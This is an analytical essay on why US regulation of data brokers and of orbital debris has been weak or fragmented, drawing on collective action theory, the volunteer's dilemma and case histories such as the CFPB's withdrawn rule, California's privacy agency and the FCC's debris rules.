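No US federal agency has regulating data brokers as its main task, in large part because brokers know exactly what a rule would cost them, while most people in their files do not know that the files exist. The FDA faced a similar imbalance when it tried to limit antibiotics in animal feed in 1977. The drug and livestock industries lobbied against the limits, while the patients who would have benefited did not know that they would.

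### The arithmetic of lobbying

The American economist Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people who share an interest do not necessarily organise to pursue it. A successful campaign benefits everyone in the group, including those who did nothing, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. In a small group, one member's share of the gain may still be large enough to justify the effort, and the others can see who is not helping. In a very large group, each share is tiny and nobody notices who does not help.

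Suppose a privacy rule would cost 500 firms $2 million each and would be worth $8 to each of 200 million people. Its benefits of $1.6 billion would exceed its cost of $1 billion, so it would be worth adopting. But a citizen who spends an hour writing to a senator gives up more than $8 worth of time, and if her letter has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the matter, its expected benefit to her is less than a thousandth of a cent. If each firm spent 1% of what it stands to lose, or $20,000, the firms would together have $10 million for lobbying. To match that sum, campaigners would have to persuade 1.25 million people to donate the full $8 they stand to gain.

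Data brokers are also tempted to leave the lobbying to one another, and 500 firms is not a very small group. Trade associations get around this by offering benefits that only members receive, such as legal advice. Olson called these benefits selective incentives. The largest firms may also have enough at stake to pay for a lobbyist on their own.

For years, economists used this logic mainly to explain bad regulation, such as rules that protected an industry from competition at the public's expense. Kahn (1990), in *The Politics of Unregulation*, objected that the theory concerns the strength of small groups, whatever they want. If they can obtain a rule that harms the public, they can also prevent one that would help it. He cited the cotton and textile industries, which had helped weaken safety standards for flammable fabrics.

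### Four kinds of regulatory politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson gave a fuller account in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a book of case studies he edited. He asked whether a policy's costs fall on a few identifiable groups or on nearly everyone, and asked the same about its benefits.

| Kind of politics | Costs | Benefits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian | Spread | Spread | Public pensions |
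| Interest group | Concentrated | Concentrated | Labour law, with employers against unions |
| Client | Spread | Concentrated | A tax break for one industry |
| Entrepreneurial | Concentrated | Spread | Car safety standards |

A law to control data brokers would impose costs on a few firms and spread its benefits across the public. By Olson's logic, such laws are the least likely to pass. Wilson called this kind of politics "entrepreneurial" because it needs an entrepreneur, someone who speaks for an unorganised public and makes the opponents look bad.

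DeLong's *Models of Regulation* (1982), a review of Wilson's book, reports an objection by the law professor Peter Schuck, who asked what happens in the common case where nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. A person in a data broker's file, for example, cannot tell whether she will be among the few whom a stalker or swindler finds through it. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter of a textbook on political analysis, instead sorts issues by whether each side is organised, partly because politics itself shapes who bears the costs. It notes that future victims of gun violence are hard to organise because they don't yet know who they are. Most future victims of data brokers are in the same position, so untraceable harm makes the stakes more uneven.

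Public attention can offset some of this advantage. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, the closing chapter of a book on corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan, Culpepper (2010) concluded that the more the public cares about an issue, the less managers can bend the rules to suit themselves. He called the usual alternative "quiet politics", in which firms get their way through expertise and private negotiation while voters' attention is elsewhere. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) argued that groups with less money could still win if they drew press coverage to their cause, but attention does not guarantee this. Swiss business lost public votes on executive pay and immigration, but won one on inheritance tax after persuading the press that the tax would kill small and medium-sized firms.

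Laws whose benefits are spread across many people and whose costs fall on a few do pass, though Olson's arithmetic alone gives no reason to expect it. The American lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an attack on car makers, in 1965. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing in March 1966. Congress passed a car safety law that September. Nader had done work that millions of drivers had no reason to do themselves, and the scandal over the investigation helped the law pass.

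In *Billionaire Backlash*, Culpepper and Taeku Lee argue that corporate scandals can regularly mobilise the public against organised business interests, as long as voters do not already see the scandals as partisan. Karpf, in *Book Review*, finds their evidence strong but doubts that the mechanism will last, because it depends on an independent press, while very rich men have been buying news organisations and social networks.

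### What brokers sell and which sales the credit law covers

Data brokers gather records from shops, websites, phone apps, court files, property registers and one another. When the FTC studied nine of them in 2014, it found three main lines of business: selling marketing lists, helping companies confirm identities and detect fraud, and running "people search" sites where anyone could look up an address. One of the nine held 3,000 pieces of information or inferences about nearly every American consumer. Brokers also grouped people under labels such as "Expectant Parent" and "Diabetes Interest". Jackson (2026), in *California's Privacy Delete Button*, writes that brokers also collect search histories, location trails, details about children and, in some cases, Social Security numbers.

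Some of what data brokers sell is useful, since a bank that can check an applicant's details is harder to defraud. Other buyers use the same products to find victims. In 1999 a man in New Hampshire paid an online firm for the workplace address of Amy Boyer, a woman he had been stalking, then killed her there.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers only some data broker sales because its coverage depends on how the information will be used. The Act applies when a broker sells a record of someone's late rent payment to a landlord for tenant screening, but generally not when the broker sells the same record to an advertiser looking for people who might want a high-interest loan. Firms covered by the Act must take reasonable steps to keep their files accurate, let people see and dispute them, and sell only to buyers with a purpose the Act permits. Brokers can often avoid coverage by forbidding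 their customers to use the data for credit, hiring or insurance decisions.

Congress has passed laws on particular records that cover some of what the Act leaves out. It protected video rental records in 1988, after a newspaper printed a list of films rented by a Supreme Court nominee, and drivers' licence records in 1994. In 2020 a gunman found a federal judge's home address and killed her son at the door. Congress responded in 2022 with a law that lets federal judges demand that brokers stop selling their addresses, but it gave other people no such right. This fits Olson's logic closely, because judges are a small, organised group and well placed to be heard.

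The *Data Privacy Report* (2026) from Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform, describes US privacy law as a patchwork and attributes this to technology firms whose revenue depends on observing people. The main law on government surveillance of electronic communications is older still, and Congress has not meaningfully updated it since 1986 (Ozer 2025).

Another possible reading of this record is that most people do not mind very much. In a 2017 study of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the economists Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker found that many who said they cared about privacy would give away their friends' email addresses for a pizza. If the invented rule above benefited each person by $3 instead of $8, it would not be worth having. But an email address is a small thing to give away, and nobody asked the friends whether they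 minded. The experiment also cannot measure harm that falls heavily on a few people, as it did on Amy Boyer.

### The rule proposed in December 2024

The most ambitious federal attempt to bring data brokers under the Fair Credit Reporting Act was a new reading of the law that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed on December 3, 2024, under its director Rohit Chopra. Congress created the agency in 2010 to protect users of financial products.

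Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's proposed rule, a broker that sold information about a person's credit history, credit score, debts or income would have counted as a "consumer reporting agency", however the buyer meant to use it. The Bureau reasoned that lenders typically use such information to judge borrowers, so a seller should expect that use. The proposal also covered the names, addresses and Social Security numbers that credit bureaus collect for credit reports and sell separately. According to the law firm Orrick's *CFPB withdraws its proposed rule on data brokers* (2025), the rule would have limited sales for purposes such as marketing.

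Consumer Reports' *CFPB withdraws proposed rule* gives the supporters' case that the rule would have held brokers who sell financial records to the Act's standards of accuracy and openness, and protected people from scams and identity theft. The Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), the credit bureaus' trade body, opposed the rule. CDIA (2025) says it told the Bureau in a comment letter that the rule did not fit the plain text of the Act or the Bureau's power to make rules.

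By then Donald Trump had returned to office, and Russell Vought was acting director of the Bureau. Vought withdrew the proposal on May 15, 2025. In the official notice, CFPB's *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2025), he gave two main reasons and described each as sufficient on its own. The Bureau was revising its interpretation of the Act and had changed its policy objectives, and commenters had questioned the Bureau's authority to issue many of the proposals. FKKS's *CFPB Withdraws Proposed Data Broker Rule*, a law firm's note, points out that the withdrawal followed a move to dismiss all but about 300 of the Bureau's employees.

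The industry got what it had asked for, partly for reasons it had supplied, but this does not prove that its lobbying stopped the rule. Vought would probably have dropped a Chopra proposal anyway, and in his notice he treated the change of policy as a sufficient reason. The legal objection was also serious. Congress wrote the Act around the purpose of a report, and the proposal would have made purpose irrelevant for several kinds of data, so a court might have struck the rule down.

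The episode supports the theory better on timing and attention. The Bureau began asking the public about data brokers in March 2023 and took 21 months to propose a rule, less than two months before the presidency changed hands. A finished rule would have been harder to remove. Dropping an unfinished rule about the definition of a consumer report also closely fits the idea of quiet politics, because few voters could have known that they had lost anything.

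### The government as a customer

Public agencies usually act as a counterweight to an industry, but some of them buy data brokers' products. In January 2022 a panel of advisers reported on "commercially available information" to the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies. Her office released a declassified version in June 2023. The panel found that the agencies bought a great deal of this data and that it had clear intelligence value. It also found that the data covered nearly everyone and included sensitive information that the government could once have obtained only by targeting a particular person. The agencies did not fully know what they were buying, so the panel recommended that they catalogue it.

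Government agencies can buy data from brokers instead of getting a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to location data it bought from brokers. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to require a court order for such purchases. The Biden administration opposed the bill, and the Senate never voted on it.

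With data brokers, the lopsided stakes include the government's own, a case Olson did not discuss. A federal regulator that stopped brokers from collecting location data would also cut off a supply that intelligence and police agencies value, and those agencies have more access to Congress than most industries do. Their interests can still differ from the brokers', because the government can restrict sales to everyone else while keeping its own access, as it has done in some settlements.

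### Injuries that a court will not count

Class actions partly solve Olson's problem in American law. One lawyer combines thousands of small claims and takes a share of the total, so no victim has to spend much time or money. The Fair Credit Reporting Act encourages such suits by setting damages of $100 to $1,000 a person for wilful violations, even if the person cannot prove a loss.

The Supreme Court narrowed that route in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because a credit report from TransUnion, one of the three large credit bureaus, flagged him as a possible match for a name on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million.

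The Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that most of the 8,185 people with false alerts in their TransUnion files could not sue over them. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of these people to businesses, and the majority held that they had suffered a concrete injury. There was no proof that TransUnion had given the other 6,332 people's alerts to anyone, and the majority held that a risk of future harm was not enough for damages. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that Congress had created a personal right to an accurate file, and that violating that right should be enough to let a person sue.

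The ruling protects brokers less than it may seem to. People whose files a broker sold may still be able to sue in federal court, state courts set their own rules about who can bring a case, and government agencies can enforce a law without showing a personal injury. But a person must first learn of the sale, and brokers rarely have to disclose their customers. The decision therefore makes people depend more on public enforcement of a law whose main federal enforcers have limited reach.

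### Federal cases and the exception for foreign buyers

The FTC has become the closest thing to a federal regulator of data brokers, using its general power against unfair or deceptive practices. In January 2024 it reached its first settlement banning a broker, X-Mode Social, from selling sensitive location data, such as records of visits to clinics and places of worship. That December, on the day the CFPB proposed its rule, the FTC announced similar settlements with Mobilewalla and with Gravy Analytics, whose subsidiary Venntel sold location data to government agencies. The Gravy settlement allowed exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

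These cases can change one company's conduct quickly, and other firms read the settlements. But the FTC must show in each case that a practice was unfair or deceptive, and it normally cannot fine a company for a first offence. It also has to watch the rest of the economy. A broker that collects data openly and sells it for marketing may not break any federal rule.

Congress acted much more decisively when the harm involved a foreign enemy. In 2023 Justin Sherman and colleagues at Duke University bought data about serving American military personnel from brokers, including names, home addresses and health details, for as little as 12 cents a record. In March 2024 the House voted 414 to 0 to bar brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or companies those countries control. President Biden signed the ban in April as part of a larger package, and the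 FTC enforces it.

A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 goes further in some respects. It also covers businesses other than brokers, adds Cuba and Venezuela to the list of countries, and bans sales of data above set volumes, such as the precise locations of more than 1,000 American devices. Supporters of these measures could point to an identifiable enemy, and the industry lost only a small part of its sales, so brokers would have gained little money and much bad publicity by opposing them. The measures protect the state from foreign buyers but do little for people harmed by domestic buyers.

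### California's ballot and its privacy agency

Some states have done more by requiring data brokers to register. Vermont passed the first such law in 2018, and California, Texas and Oregon followed. A register lets the public see who the brokers are, which Vermont's legislators thought people could not otherwise find out, but it does not by itself restrict what brokers sell.

California went beyond registration because of Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer. A Google engineer told him at a dinner party that Americans would be alarmed to learn how much the company knew about them. According to CalMatters' *How did California's new law come about?*, technology companies had persuaded legislators to let a privacy bill stall in 2017. Mactaggart instead spent $3.2 million to put a measure on the ballot, which California's constitution allows anyone with enough signatures to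 do. In March 2018, while he was collecting signatures, newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users.

Technology companies put up $1 million to fight the measure, then decided they did not want a public campaign against privacy. Mactaggart agreed to withdraw it if the legislature passed a law. The bill passed in little over a week (Fortune, 2018), and lobbyists complained about the haste. Legislators also had reason to prefer a law to the ballot measure. CapRadio's *How One California Voter Conquered the Trillion Dollar Tech Industry* (2018) quotes a Republican member, Jay Obernolte, who thought the legislature could balance privacy and commerce better than a ballot measure would. A law passed by the legislature is also easier to amend.

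Mactaggart saw that as a weakness, and in 2020 he went back to the voters with Proposition 24, which strengthened the law, limited the legislature's power to weaken it and created the California Privacy Protection Agency. Its natural supporters were divided. The Markup reported at the time that Consumer Watchdog and Common Sense Media backed it, the American Civil Liberties Union and a coalition of advertisers opposed it, and two leading digital rights groups took no position. It passed with 56% of the vote.

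Mactaggart spent more than $9 million in all on his ballot measures, and by 2023 he was on the new agency's board, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘I’m Not in Tech’s Pocket’* (2023). He avoided Olson's collective action problem by paying almost the whole cost himself, though his own share of the benefit could not have been worth close to $9 million. Olson's theory can explain why such people are rare, but it does little to explain why this one appeared.

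The agency, now called CalPrivacy, also runs the country's first system for telling all registered brokers at once to delete a person's data. The Delete Act, which State Senator Josh Becker wrote and the governor signed in 2023, required the system. Previously, Californians had to write to each broker separately, and some brokers made that difficult. Reporters found 35 brokers with code on their deletion-request pages that hid the pages from Google's search results. Much of that code is now gone, according to The Markup's *It's easier for Californians to escape data brokers following a Markup investigation* (2026).

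California's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) opened in January 2026, and brokers had to start acting on its requests on August 1. They must check the platform every 45 days, so a request still applies if a broker acquires the data again. More than 300,000 people had signed up by July, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California's Delete Act forces brokers to erase personal data starting Aug. 1* (2026), and more than 600,000 by late November. *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (Smalley, 2026) gives an average of more than 200 deletions per user.

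CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) reports that by early October over 650 brokers were on the register, and 70% of users had had data deleted by at least 100 of them. Brokers may keep public records and information that people gave them directly. Brokers submit the deletion records themselves, so Tobin (2026) questions whether the official count shows what the public takes it to mean. Tobin's column, *The Fine Print*, runs on the blog of a company that sells a privacy app. In June, before the deadline, The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) asked readers to help test whether brokers comply.

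Even so, the platform lets people do in a few minutes online what used to take hundreds of letters. About 1.5% of Californians have used it. Many others may not have heard of it in its first year, but the small share fits Olson's expectation that most people will do nothing about a harm they cannot see, even when acting takes little effort.

### Whether California already has a dedicated regulator

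CalPrivacy has the legal powers of a regulator. Its board decides enforcement cases, and in September 2026 it fined a Virginia broker $36,400 for registering late (Law360, *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*). On December 4 CalPrivacy (2026) opened formal rulemaking on the signals that web browsers can send to refuse the sale of data. The agency also seeks new powers and duties for itself and others. It sponsored a law, which the governor signed in September, that requires businesses from January 2027 to delete information on request even if they got it from a third party (CalPrivacy, *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights*, 2026).

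CalPrivacy's main task is consumer privacy, which covers data brokers and most large businesses. Its biggest fine, close to $3 million, was against the delivery company Federal Express. Like the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the European data protection authorities, it is a dedicated regulator built around a problem, in its case the misuse of personal data by business. It is not a regulator of the broker industry alone, though it has a register, a deletion system and penalties designed for that industry.

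Even in California, the state's privacy agency covers only part of the risk. The state's privacy law largely exempts data covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and it applies to businesses, so the agency cannot stop a federal department from buying location records. People in other states cannot use DROP, California's platform for asking data brokers to delete personal information.

California therefore shows that a dedicated regulator for personal data is workable in the United States, and that lopsided stakes can delay one without ruling it out. Creating the regulator took a rich and persistent campaigner, a well-timed scandal and a ballot measure to bypass the legislature. The first two could also arise nationally, but the US Constitution has no national ballot measure, so a campaigner would still need Congress, which listens to both the industry's lobbyists and the government agencies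 that buy its data. Congress could also weaken California's system by passing a national privacy law that overrides state ones, and CalPrivacy has been lobbying against such a law.

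## Space debris and split authority

Dead satellites and fragments in orbit have several federal overseers, each with power over a different part of a space mission, whereas data brokers have one main overseer, the FTC, whose powers are limited. Having more agencies does not guarantee better coverage, because each can leave the work and the blame to the others.

### Many possible regulators and no volunteer

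The American law professor William Buzbee described this problem in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003). In the "tragedy of the commons", herders share a pasture and each adds animals until the grass is gone. Buzbee argued that regulators similarly tend to neglect a shared opportunity to regulate when many bodies could act on a harm but none controls an area that matches its causes and effects. Campaigners do not know which office to approach, so they divide their demands and each office hears only a few of them. Officials cannot control other agencies, whose decisions may make a new rule useless, and they are unlikely to be blamed for doing nothing. Buzbee still expected occasional bursts of strict regulation after events that the public sees as a crisis.

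The sociologist Andreas Diekmann had already analysed a game with much the same structure in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Each of N players decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to volunteer, which lowers their own payoff by c. If at least one player volunteers, everyone gets a benefit b, which is larger than c. If nobody volunteers, nobody gets anything.

Suppose the players are alike and each holds back with the same probability, q. A player who acts gets b − c for certain. A player who holds back gets b unless all the other N − 1 players also hold back, so the expected gain is b(1 − q^(N−1)). In equilibrium the two choices must be equally good, because otherwise everyone would pick the better one, so q^(N−1) = c/b. The chance that all N players hold back is therefore q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

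If acting costs half of what it brings each player, the results are as follows.

| Possible regulators | Chance that a given one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 21% | 40% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |

As more regulators join, the chance that nobody acts rises towards c/b, which is 50% here. The largest increase comes from adding the second regulator.

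Real agencies differ and can talk to one another. The game also has other equilibria, in which one player acts and everyone else relies on it, but Diekmann (1993) notes that players usually cannot reach these without coordination. A law that names one responsible agency provides that coordination. In laboratory experiments published in 2017, Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but that larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer, contrary to the theory. According to *Let George Do It*, a paper on the game, it is also easy to find large groups that have overcome the problem.

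Other scholars expect agencies to compete for work. The economist William Niskanen argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that officials try to enlarge their budgets, so agencies with a plausible claim to a problem should all seek responsibility for it. James Q. Wilson took a middle position in *Bureaucracy* (1989), arguing that agencies value autonomy more than size and avoid tasks that bring them rivals and critics or that differ from what their staff already do.

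The American record on debris fits Wilson's account best. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the use of radio frequencies, took on debris without clear instructions from Congress, which Buzbee's theory gives little reason to expect. But the FCC has refused responsibility for matters further from radio, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses rocket launches, abandoned its own debris rule.

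### How debris multiplies

Objects in low Earth orbit, the region below an altitude of 2,000 kilometres, travel at more than seven kilometres a second. Their paths cross at all angles, so they typically collide at around ten kilometres a second. At that speed an aluminium ball one centimetre across has as much energy as a one-tonne car moving at a little over 40 kilometres an hour, and can disable a satellite. A larger object can shatter one. In February 2009 a dead Russian satellite, Cosmos 2251, hit a working American one, Iridium 33, and the two broke into more than 2,000 pieces large enough to track.

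Every fragment can then hit something else. The reasoning that Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais set out in 1978 can be reduced to a simple equation for one band of altitudes:

change in N per year = L + kN² − N/T

Here N is the number of objects, L is what new launches leave behind, and T is the average number of years before the thin upper air drags an object down. The middle term represents collisions and contains N² because twice as many objects make about four times as many pairs that could collide. The constant k reflects how easily a pair collides and how many fragments result. If launches stopped, L would be zero, but the number of objects would keep growing wherever N was greater than 1/(kT). This threshold is far lower at 800 kilometres, where a dead satellite can stay up for a century or more, than at 400 kilometres, where one may come down within a year or two.

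Some bands appear to have passed that threshold. In *From debris mitigation to orbital sustainability*, Turnock (2026), a former head of the UK Space Agency, reports a European Space Agency (ESA) finding that debris would keep increasing even if nobody launched another spacecraft. Researchers reach such results by simulating the known objects decades into the future many times, with collisions occurring at random according to their probability. ESA estimated that at the end of 2024 there were about 40,000 tracked objects, including some 11,000 working satellites, and more than a million pieces of debris larger than one centimetre. Most of those pieces are too small to track, so satellite operators cannot steer around them.

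To estimate the immediate risk from a single close approach, operators combine the predicted positions of two objects with the uncertainty in each and calculate the chance of a collision. Many operators move a satellite when that chance exceeds 1 in 10,000. SpaceX, which owns most of the working satellites in orbit, uses a much stricter threshold. It told the FCC that its Starlink satellites had made about 144,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025.

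In *An Orbital House of Cards* (2025), Sarah Thiele and colleagues estimated how soon objects in orbit would collide if all this steering stopped, for example because a solar storm disabled the satellites' controls. They treated the objects in each thin layer of altitude like molecules in a gas, moving at random, and multiplied their density, size and relative speed to get a collision rate. The inverse of that rate is the average wait for a collision, which was less than a week in mid-2025, compared with more than three months in 2018. If the average wait were five days, the chance of a collision in the first 24 hours would be 1 − e^(−1/5), or about 18%. The calculation is not a forecast, since operators do steer, but it shows how much safety in orbit now depends on continuous control.

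### Who controls what in the United States

The FCC has the strongest rules. Since 2004 it has required companies that want a satellite licence to explain how they will limit debris. It updated those rules in 2020, and in 2022 it decided that the usual guideline, which let a dead satellite stay in low orbit for up to 25 years, was no longer sustainable. Operators that plan to let a satellite burn up in the atmosphere must now dispose of it as soon as practicable after its mission ends, and within five years (FCC, 2024).

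The FCC can also punish a company that breaks its promises. In October 2023 it imposed its first fine over debris, $150,000, on the television company Dish Network. Dish had agreed to raise an old satellite about 300 kilometres above its working orbit, but the satellite ran short of fuel and Dish left it only about 122 kilometres above that orbit. In an earlier case, the FCC had refused to license four tiny satellites from a start-up, Swarm Technologies, because it feared they would be too small to track. Swarm launched them anyway on an Indian rocket in January 2018, and paid $900,000 to settle the case.

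The FCC does not license satellites that the Defense Department owns, but companies that sell services to the military do need a licence, according to Breaking Defense's *FCC approves satellite spectrum license streamlining* (2026). The FCC also has little control over the rocket that launches a satellite. The last section of a rocket, the upper stage, often reaches orbit with its cargo, and an abandoned one can weigh several tonnes.

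The FAA, which licenses commercial launches and re-entries, is responsible for upper stages. In *Mitigation Methods for Launch Vehicle Upper Stages* (2023), it proposed requiring companies to remove their upper stages from orbit within 25 years of launch. It withdrew the proposal on January 15, 2026, saying in the official notice, *Mitigation Methods for Launch Vehicle Upper Stages* (2026), that it wanted to consider the public comments further. PRIA's unofficial summary, *FAA Pulls Plug on Rocket Trash Rule*, counts 40 comments, including six on cost and seven on the FAA's legal authority, and notes that the agency may still propose a new rule after its review.

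Some companies had already improved without the rule. SpaceX told ProPublica that 13 of 134 Falcon 9 upper stages (nearly 10%) stayed in orbit after delivering their cargo in 2024, and three of 165 (under 2%) did in 2025. A company that launches often and operates thousands of satellites has its own reasons to keep orbits clear. Companies that launch less have weaker reasons, and a binding rule would have affected them most.

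Other agencies watch objects in orbit but do not regulate debris. The Defense Department tracks them, and the Commerce Department has built a system that warns operators of possible collisions. Commerce's Office of Space Commerce also licenses private satellites that photograph the Earth. The consultant Doug Dawson suggests in CircleID's *Who Should Regulate Space?* (2026) that the FCC filled a regulatory gap at a time when few people worried about debris because there were only about 1,400 working satellites.

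### The fight over the FCC's authority

The FCC's legal basis for regulating debris is indirect. The Communications Act of 1934 lets it manage radio frequencies, and the FCC has reasoned since 2004 that debris threatens the orbiting communications equipment that uses them. Leaders of the House Science Committee have disputed this legal basis in letters to three successive FCC chairs.

The first of these disputes weakened a rule on collision risk. In April 2020 the FCC published draft rules that would have let it refuse a licence to a satellite network with a combined collision risk above 1 in 1,000. ExecutiveGov's *House Panel Asks FCC to Delay Vote on Proposed Space Debris Rules* reports that the committee asked for a delay because Congress had given the FCC no clear authority. The FCC voted that month anyway, but it applied the limit only to individual satellites and asked for more comments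 on the risk from whole networks. One satellite at the limit is fairly safe, but 10,000 of them would produce ten collisions on average. The actual figure would be lower, because the FCC lets companies count the risk as zero while a satellite can steer.

The dispute returned when the FCC proposed to replace its entire satellite rulebook. In February 2026 the House Science Committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, asked the FCC to drop the proposal or confine it to radio. They argued that Congress had explicitly given authority over launches to the Transportation Department and over remote sensing to the Commerce Department, but had never given the FCC power over space safety or debris (House Science Committee, 2026). Their letter also cited a 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading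 of an unclear law.

The FCC did not reply. On July 21 Babin and Lofgren (2026) called this "unacceptable" and warned that they would consider legislation and oversight. The commissioners adopted the new rules the next day. The FCC chairman, Carr (2026), then wrote that the final version responded to the committee by defining the limits of the FCC's review. He again defended the agency's debris rules as a by-product of managing radio frequencies.

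The new rulebook makes licensing easier but keeps much of the debris control. According to *Ground Control to Major Reform*, a law firm's note to clients (Perry and Goel, 2026), the FCC will presume that applications that comply with its rules are in the public interest. It may also grant a licence before it has a final debris plan, but the company cannot launch until the FCC has approved that plan. Every licensee must share data on where its satellites are and where they are heading. The FCC also asked for comments on expanding its debris requirements.

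The FCC declined to regulate a satellite's purpose. On July 9 it approved radio frequencies for Eärendil-1, a test satellite by the start-up Reflect Orbital that will unfold a reflector 18 metres on each side and direct sunlight at the ground at night. The company hopes to operate as many as 50,000 satellites. Nearly 1,900 people and organisations sent comments, mostly in opposition, and many were concerned about astronomy and wildlife. The FCC replied that the reflector was beyond its authority, according to *Getting to yes—or no* in The Space Review. No other federal agency had clear authority over it either.

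The FAA has also tried to reduce its own oversight by proposing to exempt many commercial launch licences from environmental laws, arguing that environmental reviews delay launches without protecting the public (Morgan Lewis, *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities*, 2026).

### Why plans for a single authority stalled

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, governments must authorise and continually supervise what their companies do in space. The FCC, the FAA and the Commerce Department each check part of a mission, but none has clear power to approve a private space station, a satellite that repairs others, or a mine on the Moon. American officials have spent a decade on plans for "mission authorization", a single approval covering whatever a spacecraft does after launch. It could have let one agency set conditions for the activities that no licence covers,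 though it would not have solved the whole debris problem.

In 2016 the Obama administration proposed giving the Transportation Department authority over new kinds of commercial space activity. In 2018 the House passed a bill that would have given that authority to the Commerce Department, but the Senate did not act on it. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed splitting the authority between the FAA and the Office of Space Commerce, while the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would have given it to the Office of Space Commerce alone. Neither proposal became law.

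The split also runs through Congress, which partly explains the problem. The House Science Committee cites a House rule giving it jurisdiction over outer space, while the Energy and Commerce Committee oversees the FCC. Giving debris to the Commerce Department would keep it within the Science Committee's jurisdiction. Babin and Lofgren belong to different parties, so their dispute with the FCC is not partisan. However, the Senate has a single committee for communications, aviation and commerce, and it has not settled the question either.

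Companies also needed a decision less than they claimed. Babin told a hearing in July 2026 that uncertainty had discouraged investment for years, but three American companies have launched lunar landers under existing arrangements, and a Northrop Grumman subsidiary has extended the lives of two communications satellites by docking with them under the same arrangements. Companies that can fly without a new law will lobby less hard for one, especially when an agency that could approve their missions could also reject them.

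The current plan avoids Congress. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose a way of approving new kinds of mission. The Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) proposes a voluntary certificate for companies. The office would send each application to other agencies and decide within 120 days, with a presumption of approval. The FCC could then waive its own debris rules for the mission and require compliance with the certificate as a condition of the radio licence.

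In July the office announced that it would invite the first applications. US companies had until October 5 to express interest, according to Morgan Lewis' *OSC Moves Ahead with Certification Framework for Novel Commercial Space Missions* (2026), and the office intends to start with mission types that others have already flown. Its director, Taylor Jordan, told Congress that the office would need a new law to fill the gaps completely, and that only Congress could make the certificate compulsory.

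Even a compulsory certificate would leave authority over debris divided. The plan excludes ordinary communications and Earth-observation satellites, which make up most of the traffic, because existing agencies license them. It also exempts government missions. If the FCC waived its debris rules for certified missions, Commerce would oversee the disposal of a satellite repair craft, while the FCC would oversee the disposal of the satellite it repaired.

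### Why one country cannot solve it

Debris can hit any country's satellites, so good American rules would only partly protect American satellites. In January 2007, for example, China destroyed one of its own old weather satellites with a missile, which no American licensing rule could have prevented. The strike created more than 3,000 trackable fragments, many of which will stay in orbit for decades.

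No world regulator governs orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for the space activities of its companies. A 1972 treaty makes a state liable for damage that its space object causes to another in orbit, but only if the state or its people were at fault. A claimant would have to show whose object it was and what the operator did wrong, which is impossible for most fragments. Neither government brought a formal claim after the 2009 collision, even though the owners of both satellites were known.

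Technical guidelines cover some of what treaties leave out. The Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, a forum of national space agencies, issued its first set in 2002, which included the 25-year limit that the FCC later shortened. The UN's space committee, which decides by consensus, adopted guidelines based on them in 2007 and 21 broader ones on sustainability in 2019. A country that ignores them faces no penalty. Turnock still considers them influential, because Britain, France, the United States and others have written similar requirements into their licences. He observes that compliance has improved, especially among companies, but that the orbits have continued to fill up.

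On some global problems, governments have no agreement at all to coordinate their policies. In *International Nonregimes* (2007), Radoslav Dimitrov, Detlef Sprinz and colleagues urged scholars to study these problems. They reasoned that a theory built only on successful treaties cannot be used to identify which causes matter, because failures might share the same ones. Dimitrov's earlier book, *Science and International Environmental Policy* (2006), compared ozone loss and acid rain, which produced treaties, with deforestation and the decline of coral reefs, which did not. He found that governments tended to cooperate when scientists could reliably show them how the damage crossed borders.

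Debris is a difficult case for this explanation. Nobody doubts that it crosses borders, but governments have agreed only on guidelines for it, not a treaty.

*Why Cooperate?* (2007), by the economist Scott Barrett, offers a better guide by sorting global problems according to how many countries must contribute. One country with a suitable rocket could deflect an asteroid and save everyone. Eradicating smallpox required every country to eliminate it, because the disease could have spread again from any that failed. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. Climate change depends on total emissions, so large countries matter most and no country can solve it alone.

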